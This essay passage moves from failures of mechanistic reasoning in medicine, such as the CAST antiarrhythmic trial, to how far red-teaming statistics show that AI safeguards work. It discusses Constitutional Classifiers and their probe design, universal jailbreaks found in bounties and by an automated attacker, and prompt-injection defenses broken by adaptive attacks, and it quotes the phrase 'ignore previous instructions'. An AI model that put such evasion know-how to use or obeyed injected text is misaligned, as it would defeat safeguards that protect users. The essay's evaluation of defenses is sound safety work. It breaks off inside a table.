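Maloney (1989) reports in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that, by drug manufacturers' estimates, more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide when the news broke. If all of them had resembled the trial's patients, the two drugs would have caused nearly 10,000 additional deaths or cardiac arrests in ten months. Many were taking the drugs for other conditions, so this figure is only a rough guide. Howick cites a far higher estimate, that antiarrhythmic drugs killed more people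 every year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War, but it covers the entire class of drugs.

### Why the trial came so late

A warning had appeared seven years before CAST began. In 1980 the cardiologist John Hampton and colleagues in Nottingham tested lorcainide, a similar drug, on about a hundred patients with suspected heart attacks. It suppressed arrhythmias, but 9 of 48 patients on the drug died, against 1 of 47 on placebo. If the drug had no effect on survival, a split that uneven would occur in fewer than two trials out of a hundred. But Hampton's team had planned to measure arrhythmias, and they followed the rule that an unexpected result in any other outcome is only a hypothesis for the next study. *The Lancet* and several cardiology journals rejected the paper. Sensible Medicine's *Publication Bias and Therapeutic Fashion*, which tells the story, says the paper was published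 only after CAST.

Most early trials could not have shown whether the drugs saved lives. They were small and measured arrhythmias instead of deaths, according to an article in the James Lind Library, a collection on the history of testing treatments. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (Pratt and Moye, 1990) reports that the drug companies' data on more than 3,000 patients contained no sign of the danger. This is probably because patients with heart disease often die suddenly, so a doctor has little reason to suspect the drug without a similar untreated group for comparison.

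The companies also had an interest in leaving deaths out of the trials. Leefmann assumes for the sake of argument that an account by the philosopher Bennett Holman is correct. In that account, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the companies held a conference on what evidence a drug would need for approval. Trials could count deaths or, more cheaply, extra beats. Most of the speakers favored extra beats, and the chair, a cardiologist with company funding, cut off critical discussion. The FDA accepted the cheaper measure, although several of its people acknowledged that suppressing extra beats did not guarantee a benefit. Maloney complained in a 1989 editorial that advertisements had played down the drugs' known tendency to cause arrhythmias, which supports part of Holman's account.

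Even Bernard Lown, a leading proponent of the idea that extra heartbeats trigger sudden death, thought that only a minority of patients needed treatment for them. Clinicians could therefore have questioned, without any new trial, the inference that because extra beats can kill, they should be suppressed in everyone who has them.

### Where the chain broke

A little algebra shows what CAST established about the mechanism. Let a be the drug's effect on the number of extra beats, b the effect of extra beats on the risk of death, and c the drug's effect on that risk by every other route. If the effects simply add up, then

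change in risk = a × b + c.

The early trials measured how much the drugs reduced extra heartbeats. CAST admitted only patients whose extra beats the drugs had greatly reduced. If extra beats are at all dangerous, that reduction should have lowered the risk of death. Instead, the risk of death or cardiac arrest rose by nearly five percentage points. The drugs were killing people in some way that the reasoning had left out, and this must have raised the risk by at least as much.

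Philosophers of medicine call it *masking* when a second mechanism cancels or outweighs the expected one. CAST may be a case of masking, in which fewer extra beats brought a real benefit but something else did greater harm. But b could also have been close to zero. Extra beats might have been just a sign of a damaged heart, in which case the middle arrow was wrong. Pratt and Moye mention that arrhythmias killed about as few patients in the placebo group as in earlier trials among heart attack survivors who had no ventricular arrhythmias. If so, the drugs had little risk to remove, which points to the second explanation. Beta blockers, another kind of heart drug, improve survival in patients like these, but Maloney notes that this seems unrelated to suppressing extra beats.

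How the drugs killed patients has to be partly inferred. They can cause dangerous heart rhythms, and a later review, *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, attributes the additional deaths to scarred heart muscle and poor blood supply in the patients. If that is right, the same drug could be much safer in a heart without such damage. Yet guidelines extended the warning against flecainide to several related drugs and to many other forms of heart disease, without data on those patients. Another review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, calls this a major error of interpretation. The trial had shown that the drugs killed people in one population, but deciding who else was in danger required some idea of how they did so. One response to CAST was to study mechanisms more closely. According to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy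 of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, European cardiologists drew up a new classification of 22 drugs by their effects on particular channels, receptors and pumps in heart cells.

Doctors overlooked the danger for so long because they relied on a *surrogate outcome*, which researchers measure in place of the outcome they care about because it is quicker or cheaper. In this case, they measured extra heartbeats instead of deaths. A surrogate is safe only if changing it reliably changes the real outcome and the treatment has no other important effects on that outcome. In the algebra, b must be known and c must be small. Even a strong correlation between the surrogate and the real outcome doesn't establish either condition.

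An AI developer could make the same mistake. Suppose engineers install a filter that deletes the phrase "ignore previous instructions" from web pages, and they confirm that the phrase no longer reaches the model. They have measured a, but b may be close to zero, because injections that use different wording may succeed just as often. And c may be large if the company relies on the filter and gives its assistant access to customer records.

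### Hormones, infants and mucus

Unlike the heart drugs, hormone replacement therapy had support from comparative studies as well as a plausible mechanism. Estrogen seemed to lower fats in the blood, widen blood vessels and reduce clotting, all of which could benefit the heart. Howick describes a 1987 study that compared 2,656 women who took estrogen with 3,437 who did not, and found lower death rates among the users from every cause except cancer. Other studies gave similar results, and doctors prescribed the therapy widely. In 2002, a large randomized trial found more heart disease, strokes and breast cancer among the women who took hormones.

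In the older comparisons, women who did not take hormones were also more likely to die by homicide, which estrogen could not plausibly prevent. The women who took hormones must have differed from the others in ways the researchers had not adjusted for. Random assignment in the 2002 trial made such differences much less likely.

The proposed mechanism also included several ways in which estrogen might protect the heart but none in which it might cause harm. Some researchers have since proposed the "timing hypothesis", that hormones protect the heart only in women aged 50 to 59. Many of the women in the randomized trial were over 60. If the hypothesis is true, the original reasoning was partly right, and the mistake was applying it to older women. But many people question the hypothesis, and an explanation devised to reconcile conflicting results needs its own test. Either way, agreement between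 a comparative study and a mechanism is weak support when both are flawed, and here it may have made people less inclined to look for the flaws.

The advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts rested on a simpler argument. Doctors reasoned that a baby lying on its back could choke on vomit. *An Introduction to Mechanisms* (Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde, 2018) reports that when researchers eventually compared sleeping positions, they found that the advice had led to tens of thousands of infant deaths. It cites a 2005 review by Gilbert and colleagues of the observational studies and of recommendations since 1940.

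The argument about choking was about only one danger. Even if babies had choked more often on their backs, sleeping on the front could still have been worse overall. The argument left out whatever makes front sleeping dangerous, and that harm outweighed any benefit from less choking. Researchers could discover the mistake without identifying the missing mechanism, by comparing how often babies died in each position.

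A recent case comes from intensive care, where patients on ventilators often have thick mucus that is hard to clear. Many doctors gave them drugs to loosen it, expecting that the mucus would clear more easily, the patient would breathe better, and the ventilator could come off sooner. The MARCH trial, which reported in 2026, tested two such treatments, carbocisteine and a strong salt solution inhaled as a mist. Mac Sweeney summarizes the results in *Why Physiology Is Never Enough*. The investigators randomly assigned 1,956 patients to receive carbocisteine, the salt solution, both or neither, in addition to usual care. The median time on a ventilator was 186.1 hours with carbocisteine and 172.7 hours without it. It was 184.5 hours with the salt solution and 174.3 hours without it.

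Neither treatment shortened ventilation. Carbocisteine also led to more cases of serious bleeding in the stomach and upper gut, and the salt solution led to more cases of narrowed airways and low oxygen. Staff knew which treatment each patient was getting, but any enthusiasm for the drugs would probably have made the results look better.

It is harder to say which link failed. The treatments may not have loosened the mucus enough, looser mucus may make little difference to when a patient can breathe alone, or side effects may have masked a small benefit. Time on the ventilator was the right outcome for deciding whether to use the drugs, but it can't show which explanation is correct. Designing a better treatment would also require measuring the mucus.

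Mac Sweeney lists several earlier failures in intensive care. Low doses of dopamine were supposed to protect failing kidneys by increasing blood flow and urine output, but a randomized trial found no significant protection. Urine output was the surrogate for kidney protection. Strict control of blood sugar brought patients' readings closer to normal but increased deaths.

### Howick's two problems and two conditions

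Howick argues that failures like these have two general causes. One is that the relevant mechanisms are hard to identify. Every swallowed drug passes through the body's metabolism, and a standard chart of metabolic pathways comes with 49 explanatory notes, some of them marking steps that are unknown. Researchers therefore can't be sure they have found every process a drug triggers.

The other problem is predicting how a mechanism will respond to an intervention, even when researchers have identified it correctly. Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat. Mechanisms also work only some of the time, and the uncertainty accumulates along a chain of them. If three links are independent and each holds in 80% of patients, the whole chain holds in only about half. In practice the links may well depend on each other, and other chains may lead to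 harm, so the net effect is hard to calculate.

These problems lead Howick to two conditions for relying on mechanistic reasoning:

1. Researchers have identified the mechanisms that link the treatment to the outcome, and have established how they behave when someone intervenes on them.
2. The reasoning explicitly takes into account that the mechanisms are complex and work only with some probability.

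The outcome must also be one that matters to patients, such as living longer or feeling better. The case for the heart drugs clearly failed the first condition, because nobody had established how using a drug to suppress a damaged heart's extra beats affects its risk of fibrillation. Howick thinks radiotherapy for large goiters meets both conditions, though much of the support for it came from clinical studies, as the last section noted.

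The first condition may be too strict if it requires a nearly complete account of the mechanism. *Mechanisms in clinical practice* (Tonelli and Williamson, 2020) gives the example of ivacaftor, a drug for cystic fibrosis. The disease comes from mutations in the gene for a protein that lets chloride through the cell surface. In a small group of patients, the protein reaches the surface but works poorly, and researchers designed ivacaftor to activate it. They did not fully understand how the faulty protein leads to lung disease, but the drug improved patients' health in trials. In 2017 the FDA extended its use, on mechanistic grounds, to similar mutations that no randomized trial had covered.

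Ivacaftor acts on the faulty protein known to cause cystic fibrosis, whereas encainide suppressed extra heartbeats that might have been only a sign of heart damage. An incomplete account of a mechanism is less worrying when a treatment repairs a known cause of the disease than when it changes something that merely accompanies it. Even so, a repair can have side effects, and doctors tested ivacaftor in patients before relying on it.

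### Treatments that nobody could explain

Doctors have also done well with treatments they did not understand. Besides aspirin, Howick mentions general anesthesia, whose mechanism is still not well understood. Another example is deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes whose current suppresses the tremors of advanced Parkinson's disease. Researchers have not identified its mechanism with any certainty. These cases count strongly against a rule that doctors must know how a treatment works before using it. They count less against Williamson's demand for evidence that some mechanism exists, as the last section explained.

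Doctors can see the results of all these treatments. A surgeon knows within minutes whether a patient is unconscious, and a neurologist can watch a tremor stop. The outcome they see is the one that matters, and the effect is large and comes soon after the treatment. None of this was true of the heart drugs. At the rates in CAST, a doctor who gave them to 20 patients would expect one or two to die or have a cardiac arrest within ten months, compared with perhaps one if nobody took them. No doctor could notice that difference from experience, so doctors relied on the supposed mechanism instead.

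Some results of defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection are easier to see than others. A refusal is visible at once, but an injection that copies a customer's files may go unnoticed for months. Years of success with brain stimulation are also a better guide to next year than the same record would be for a filter, because attackers change their tactics to get around a filter, while a tremor does not adapt to an implanted electrode.

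### Grading the evidence for a mechanism

Parkkinen and colleagues accept that mechanistic reasoning has done harm, but they think doctors should still consider evidence of mechanism. They argue that in many of the notorious cases, people had little more than a compelling story, and nobody explicitly evaluated the evidence for it. Medicine improved when people began to grade clinical studies by quality, and Parkkinen and colleagues want the same for evidence of mechanism. GRADE, a widely used scheme for rating medical evidence, doesn't cover the assumptions about mechanisms behind the design of clinical studies.

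Wilde (2023), in *The EBM+ movement*, names two weaknesses to check for in such an evaluation. One is story-telling, where a gripping account persuades people to stop investigating. The other is incompleteness, where the account may be true but leaves out mechanisms that mask the effect. Wilde's example is the grommet, a small tube that surgeons insert in the eardrum to drain a build-up of fluid from the middle ear. Doctors now think that grommets do nothing for this condition, even though the explanation of how they would help sounds obvious.

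For the heart drugs, a simple evaluation before 1987 might have looked like this.

| Claim | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|
| The drugs suppress extra beats. | Strong: controlled studies had measured it directly. |
| Extra beats cause fatal fibrillation. | Moderate at best: the two were correlated, but heart damage could explain both. |
| Suppressing extra beats prevents deaths. | Weak: earlier trials had not shown it. |
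| The drugs do no comparable harm. | Weak: doctors knew that they worsened the heartbeat in some patients. |

The right-hand column shows that the strong evidence concerns the claim that matters least to patients. Parkkinen and colleagues concede that this is clearer in retrospect, and hindsight is a fair worry about any such exercise. But Lown's warning and the doubts inside the FDA show that some people saw the weakness at the time. A written evaluation would have made their objections harder to dismiss at a conference.

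A harder case for Parkkinen and colleagues is dalcetrapib, a drug that raises the proportion of "good" cholesterol in the blood. They think there was arguably some good evidence that this would prevent heart disease, yet a randomized trial found no significant effect. Later work suggested that the drug helped patients with one genetic variant and harmed those with another, so the effects masked each other in the average. That may be correct, but researchers who search for subgroups after a trial can easily find one by chance. Even if researchers had carefully graded the evidence beforehand, they probably would not have predicted the failure, because nobody knew about the variants.

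Grading can therefore catch an overlooked weak link, but it can't reveal a mechanism that nobody has thought of. A trial that counts the real outcome can detect the effects of such a mechanism without identifying it. Parkkinen and colleagues agree that evidence of mechanism is not normally enough on its own to justify a treatment. Grading that evidence could still help researchers decide what to test. A low grade for "suppressing extra beats prevents deaths" would have been a good reason to count deaths from the start.

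### A biased collection of cases

We cannot tell from the famous failures alone how often mechanistic reasoning fails. Mac Sweeney points out that every trial of a biological treatment has some physiological rationale, since it would be unethical to test a treatment on patients without one. Successful treatments therefore have a mechanistic rationale too, but they get less attention, as with the trial which confirmed that shrinking a goiter helps people breathe. We would also need to know how often mechanistic reasoning succeeds, and how often treatments with a weaker rationale do.

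Mechanistic reasoning can also lead to important successes. Abacavir, an HIV drug, caused a life-threatening reaction in about 5% of the people who took it, and doctors could not predict who would react. Parkkinen and colleagues describe how researchers noticed that similar reactions to other drugs involved a particular part of the immune system, which led the researchers to a gene variant that the affected patients shared. Doctors now test for the variant before prescribing the drug, and the reaction has become much rarer.

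There is also a bias in the other direction, because lists of failures omit treatments that rest on equally weak reasoning but have never been properly tested. We know about the harm from encainide because someone eventually paid for a large trial. The lorcainide study could easily have gone unpublished if CAST had not made it interesting.

The usual examples also come from people who argue that clinical trials deserve more weight than mechanisms. In most of them, doctors relied on a mechanism *instead of* adequate testing. They are good evidence against doing that, but little evidence about whether knowing the mechanism helps when there are good trials as well. To find that out, we would need to look at cases where the trials themselves misled people. Tonelli and Williamson give the example of drotrecogin alfa, a sepsis drug that reached the market after a positive randomized trial. Its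 makers' account of how it worked was long and speculative, and many doctors found it unconvincing and were slow to prescribe the drug. Later trials failed to show any benefit, and the drug came off the market.

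## How much can red-teaming statistics show by themselves?

A red-teaming campaign in which many people attack the same system and the developer counts how often they succeed is the closest equivalent to a large clinical trial of an AI defense. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published detailed counts for its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters meant to stop people from getting Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The counts cover several versions of the filters, so we can use them to work out what attack statistics establish without knowing why a defense works.

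### The 2025 classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permitted explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but forbade helping someone purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then generated questions and answers of both kinds, and Anthropic used them to train two classifiers. One checked the user's message, and the other checked the protected model's answer as it was written and could cut it off at any point.

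The main worry was a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that works on most questions in a dangerous field. Making a weapon takes many steps, so a trick that works on one question is of limited use. To look for universal jailbreaks, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs that pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. About 183 actively took part. Anthropic described the system's design to them, gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a single strategy that got answers to all ten. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

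The version the red-teamers attacked was unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version, for chemical weapons only, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. They tested it on a fixed collection of attacks, and fewer than 5% got through, compared with 86% when the model had only its ordinary safety training. The red-teamers therefore spent their thousands of hours on a different system from the one with the low refusal rate.

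In a public challenge that followed, participants tried to jailbreak a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the classifiers. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats. Four teams got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

### A probe and a second classifier

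*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the output classifier in the original pair judged an answer without the question, so attackers could get the model to write answers that looked harmless out of context. The team replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks the question and answer together. This took 50% more computing power than the pair, so the team looked for a way to get the same protection with less.

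The system they arrived at in January 2026 works in two stages:

1. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes an answer, a linear probe computes a score from its activations at each token, z = w·h + b. In the probe that did best in tests, h joined together the activations from every layer. The system uses a running average of the scores, so one odd word cannot trigger it.
2. If the average passes a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a second classifier, which Anthropic made by retraining a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier works from the text of the conversation. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, and the system blocks the answer if that total is too high.

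The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. It can flag many harmless exchanges without much harm, because a flag only means that the second classifier checks the exchange. The probe also adds very little computation, since it uses activations that the model has to compute anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

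Training the probe raised a difficulty. It has to score an answer that is still in progress, but the labels in the training data apply to whole exchanges, and many harmful answers open with harmless sentences. Ordinary training would push the probe to treat those openings as suspicious. The team therefore weighted the error at token t by

exp(z_t/τ) / [exp(z_1/τ) + … + exp(z_T/τ)],

where z_t is the smoothed score and τ controls how unequal the weights are. Tokens with high scores dominate the training, so the probe can give a harmless opening a low score at almost no cost. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange, on the other hand, costs a great deal.

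Although probes come from interpretability research, the evidence for this one is difference-making. The team found that combining the probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers. The probe's scores also correlated less with the text classifier's, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. Neither finding required knowing what the probe responds to. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that attackers should find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its output. Counting failed attacks doesn't directly test that claim about mechanism.

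### Four campaigns

Cunningham and colleagues report human red-teaming of four systems. Participants tried to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of points taken from an unguarded model's answers. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions. The last column below treats attempts as independent.

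| System | Model it guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two stages, no probe | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Two stages with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 |

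Four of the 13 attacks on the original pair got harmful answers to all eight questions, but no attack on the January 2026 system did. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on that system, and the person who found its one vulnerability reported needing 30 hours.

### What the counts show if attempts are independent

Suppose each attempt has the same small chance of uncovering a vulnerability, independent of the others. The number of vulnerabilities found then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. If a campaign is expected to find μ vulnerabilities on average, the probability of finding none is e^(−μ) and the probability of finding exactly one is μe^(−μ).

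The newest system had one. The upper end of its interval is the expected count μ at which the chance of seeing one or fewer is 2.5%, so e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.025 and μ is about 5.6. The lower end is the μ at which the chance of seeing one or more is 2.5%, so 1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025 and μ is about 0.025. Dividing by the 198 thousand attempts gives a rate between 0.0001 and 0.028 per thousand. The upper end is more than 200 times the lower and higher than the best estimate for the original pair.

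We can also ask how surprising the newest system's result would be if it were no better than the original pair. The two campaigns found 14 vulnerabilities between them, and the newest system received 198,000 of the 893,000 attempts, or 22%. With equal rates, each vulnerability would have a 22% chance of turning up in the newest system's campaign. The chance that at most one of the 14 did is

0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 ≈ 0.15.

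A difference this large would therefore arise by chance about one time in seven. The newest system may well be better, since its estimated rate is about a quarter of the original pair's, but the campaign was too small to show this. If it had run twice as long and found two vulnerabilities, the same calculation would have given a p-value of about 0.05. Pooling all three systems that check question and answer together gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts and a p-value of about 0.045 against the original pair. But anyone who chooses what to pool after seeing the results can often get a p-value that low.

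The campaigns differed in more than their filters. Starting with the test of the two-stage system without a probe, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with their grading lists. Better-equipped attackers should make the later systems look worse than they are, but the new questions could change the result in either direction, depending on whether they were easier or harder. In the two campaigns with these revised rules, participants found 5 vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts and 1 in 198,000. The difference has a p-value of about 0.5, so it is practically no evidence that adding the probe made the system more robust. The number of attempts also depends on the filter, because Anthropic counted queries only from users whom the classifier refused more than 5% of the time. A stricter filter puts more users above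 that threshold, and counting their attempts lowers the measured rate of vulnerabilities.

When every attempt fails, the *rule of three* gives an approximate upper limit on the success rate. If each of n attempts succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so after n failures we can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 3/n. For universal jailbreaks of the January 2026 system, the limit is 3/198,000, or one in 66,000. If the true rate were at this limit, a second campaign of the same size would still have a 95% chance of finding a universal jailbreak.

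Repeated attempts also make small rates matter more. If an attack succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. An attacker who sends prompt injections to an office assistant can easily make a hundred attempts, so a 1% success rate could be a serious weakness. The security company Gray Swan publishes the chance that a single attempt will break a new model's safeguards. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% on its test of chemical weapons safeguards. If attempts were independent, fifty would give an attacker a better-than-even chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards.

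But the same 1% can describe very different situations. Every injection might work one time in a hundred, or one injection in a hundred might work every time while the rest never work. In the second situation, an attacker who picks one injection at random and sends it a hundred times still has only a 1% chance of succeeding, but an attacker who learns which one works always succeeds. A buyer can't tell from the average rate which situation they are in.

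### Why attackers don't fit the formulas

The 198,000 attempts on the January 2026 system in 1,736 hours come to one every 32 seconds. That is too fast for each to be a new strategy, so most were probably small variations on earlier ones. The number of independent trials is then closer to the number of distinct ideas, or of people, than to the number of messages. In 2025, 183 active participants found no universal jailbreak. Even if they had been a random sample of all possible attackers, the rule of three implies that up to about one attacker in sixty might still have been able to find one. In the public challenge, which had nearly twice as many participants, one team found a universal jailbreak.

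The participants in Anthropic's bounty program weren't a random sample of attackers. Anthropic chose them from 800 applicants, and people who could earn more elsewhere had less reason to apply. They found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without a probe in 569,000 attempts, so the rule of three would have put the success rate below one in 190,000. An earlier abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* presented that system as production-grade and cited its clean record as evidence of protection. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The record was accurate for the program's participants but was poor evidence of what better attackers could do.

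Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers from the US and UK found a universal jailbreak of the company's classifiers, and that the company responded with broader changes instead of only patching that attack.

One successful attack can also make later ones more likely. A jailbreak that took 198,000 attempts to find can work nearly every time for anyone who gets a copy, until the developer fixes it, whereas a drug doesn't become more dangerous to other patients after it kills one. The risk from jailbreaks therefore depends on how soon someone finds one, how far it spreads and how long the fix takes, and the success rate per attempt measures none of these.

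The defense also affects which attacks go into the sample. Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the queries from their bounty program on several versions of the model. Even on a model without any safety training, only about 16% succeeded, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers, which they would have had no reason to do against an unguarded model. Using both classifiers reduced the success rate of these queries from 14%, with ordinary safety training, to 0.5%. But the classifiers may also have forced attackers to ask weaker questions, a benefit that the success rate doesn't measure.

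Graders make mistakes, too. In the 2025 program, most of the highest-scoring reports took advantage of the grading. Some contained very long answers that earned points by their length, and Sharma and colleagues think many of them would have helped a weapon-maker much less than their scores suggest. They also acknowledge the grader could have missed some harmful answers. Nasr and colleagues, who broke twelve published defenses, checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason. When a defense has only one or two recorded failures, a single wrong grade can double the rate or bring it to zero.

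A red-teaming success rate depends partly on how success is defined. In a 2026 test of Anthropic's safeguards against cyberattacks, outside experts reported succeeding in 11 of the 22 cases they tried. Anthropic found that in nine of those 11 cases, the experts had used other models, with weaker safeguards or none, for part of the work. Under Anthropic's stricter definition, they had succeeded in only two cases. The stricter count is better for judging one model's safeguards, but a real attacker can use several models.

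The system that people test may also differ from the one that people use. During the 2025 program, a bug caused one apparent universal jailbreak by letting through up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. In August 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Tests of the classifiers could not have revealed this, however many attempts they included.

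Some of these biases make a defense look worse than it is. Participants in the 2025 program knew the design and got feedback on which answers had passed, advantages that a real attacker without scientific training would lack. The measured rate could therefore be too high or too low for the attackers that matter, and the interval around it accounts only for sampling error.

### A better attacker

In 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building a method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says it met this goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The system, Anvil, consists of many Claude sessions that attack a model in parallel and adjust their approach based on its responses.

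The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) that people in one bounty worked for 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions, with weaker ones for three others. Anthropic then had Anvil attack three generations of classifiers with the same eight questions. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than people had in 23 of the 24 combinations and did equally well in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours to find jailbreaks that gave significant harmful information.

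The human results alone would have made the classifiers look much stronger than they are against Anvil. Anvil also does better when Anthropic builds it on a stronger Claude model, so a low success rate for this year's attackers is weaker evidence about next year's. Outsiders can't easily copy the method with an ordinary Claude account, because the attacking model's safeguards blocked up to 97% of the sessions when Anthropic turned them on. An outsider would need a similarly capable model without those safeguards.

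People still found strategies that Anvil did not. Researchers sampled attacks from both, and Claude sorted them into 54 strategies. People found 48 of these and Anvil found 36, with 30 in common, so 18 were found only by people and 6 only by Anvil. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. The same method gives an estimated total of 48 × 36 / 30, or about 58 strategies, which would leave only about four undiscovered. But the method assumes that every strategy is equally easy to find. Strategies that are hard for people to find may be hard for Anvil too, and these barely affect the overlap, so the true number could be much larger.

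### What the counts are good for

Statistics work well for measuring refusals of harmless requests, because ordinary users aren't trying to trigger them and next month's requests will mostly resemble this month's. The 0.38-point increase in 2025 was measured on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents 19 additional refusals. If we treat these as independent, the 95% interval is about 0.23 to 0.59 points, and it is roughly valid here.

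Cunningham and colleagues found from a month of real traffic that the January 2026 system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, which is correct if the starting rate is 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the original pair refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and the drop from that rate is just under a third. The two intermediate systems refused even less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. An average over all traffic can also hide higher refusal rates for particular users. For instance, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

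Red-teaming statistics are also useful for comparing defenses when each faces the same attack effort. An automated attacker makes this easier because it can attack every version with the same skill. Anthropic used one called Anvil to test successive classifiers that stop people from extracting a model's hidden reasoning, and measured how many requests Anvil needed before half of its sessions succeeded. With Opus 5.5, the number rose from 2,631 for an early classifier to 9,003 for the current one. With Fable 5.1, it rose from 1,254 to 3,764.

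As these classifiers improved, the share of attacks they missed in a static test fell nearly eightyfold, from 31.5% to 0.4%, while Anvil's costs rose only three- or fourfold. The two measures have different units, so we can't compare them directly, but someone who saw only the static test could easily think the defense had become almost unbreakable. In real traffic, successful extraction fell from 18.6% to 8.1% for Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero for Fable 5.1. Anthropic cautions that it made other improvements during the same period, so the new classifiers may not account for the whole decline.

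Equal conditions also let readers compare companies. FAR.AI, a safety research organization, attacked four leading models in the same way and measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

The effort needed to break a defense, measured in hours or dollars, is usually more informative than a success rate, because almost any defense fails against enough effort. The UK government's AI Security Institute says it has jailbroken every model it has tested, and also reports an automated attack that succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers. But its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models, released six months apart, of which one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as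 the other. Measuring effort can also show where a developer has concentrated its defenses. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker says that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful ones.

The effort needed to break a defense depends on whose time we count. One participant found the vulnerability in the January 2026 system in 30 hours, but all the participants together spent 1,736 hours for that one success. The 30-hour figure is more relevant if the finder was unusually skilled and other attackers are too, while the total is more relevant if the finder was lucky.

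Both numbers are better evidence that a system can be broken with a given amount of work than that it can't be broken with less. If someone breaks the system after 30 hours, that much work is enough, but the next person may find a quicker way. The defender wants to know that nobody could do it in an afternoon, and failed attempts support that only if untried attacks are no better than the ones already tried. In medicine, random sampling can justify a similar assumption about future patients. Attackers look for the exceptions, so the assumption needs other support, which might come from knowing why the defense stops the attacks it stops.

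## Have plausible explanations of AI defenses held up against attackers who adapt?

Most published defenses come with an explanation of why they should work, and a correct explanation could justify confidence about attacks that nobody has tried. The October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues provides some evidence of how well such explanations hold up, although it was meant to criticize weak testing. It included automated attacks on twelve defenses and a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

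### Twelve defenses and their explanations

Unless noted otherwise, the table shows attack success rates. The earlier results come from the developers' own tests or from fixed attacks that Nasr and colleagues ran. The figures for the four filters come from tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and those for MELON come from tests with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The tests differ between defenses, so the table is not a ranking.

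| Defense | Why it should work | Earlier result | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Special markers keep the model's attention on the user's task. | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeating the user's request after the outside text keeps the model from forgetting it. | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| RPO | A safety prompt optimized against many attacks will also stop new ones. | — | 96–98% |
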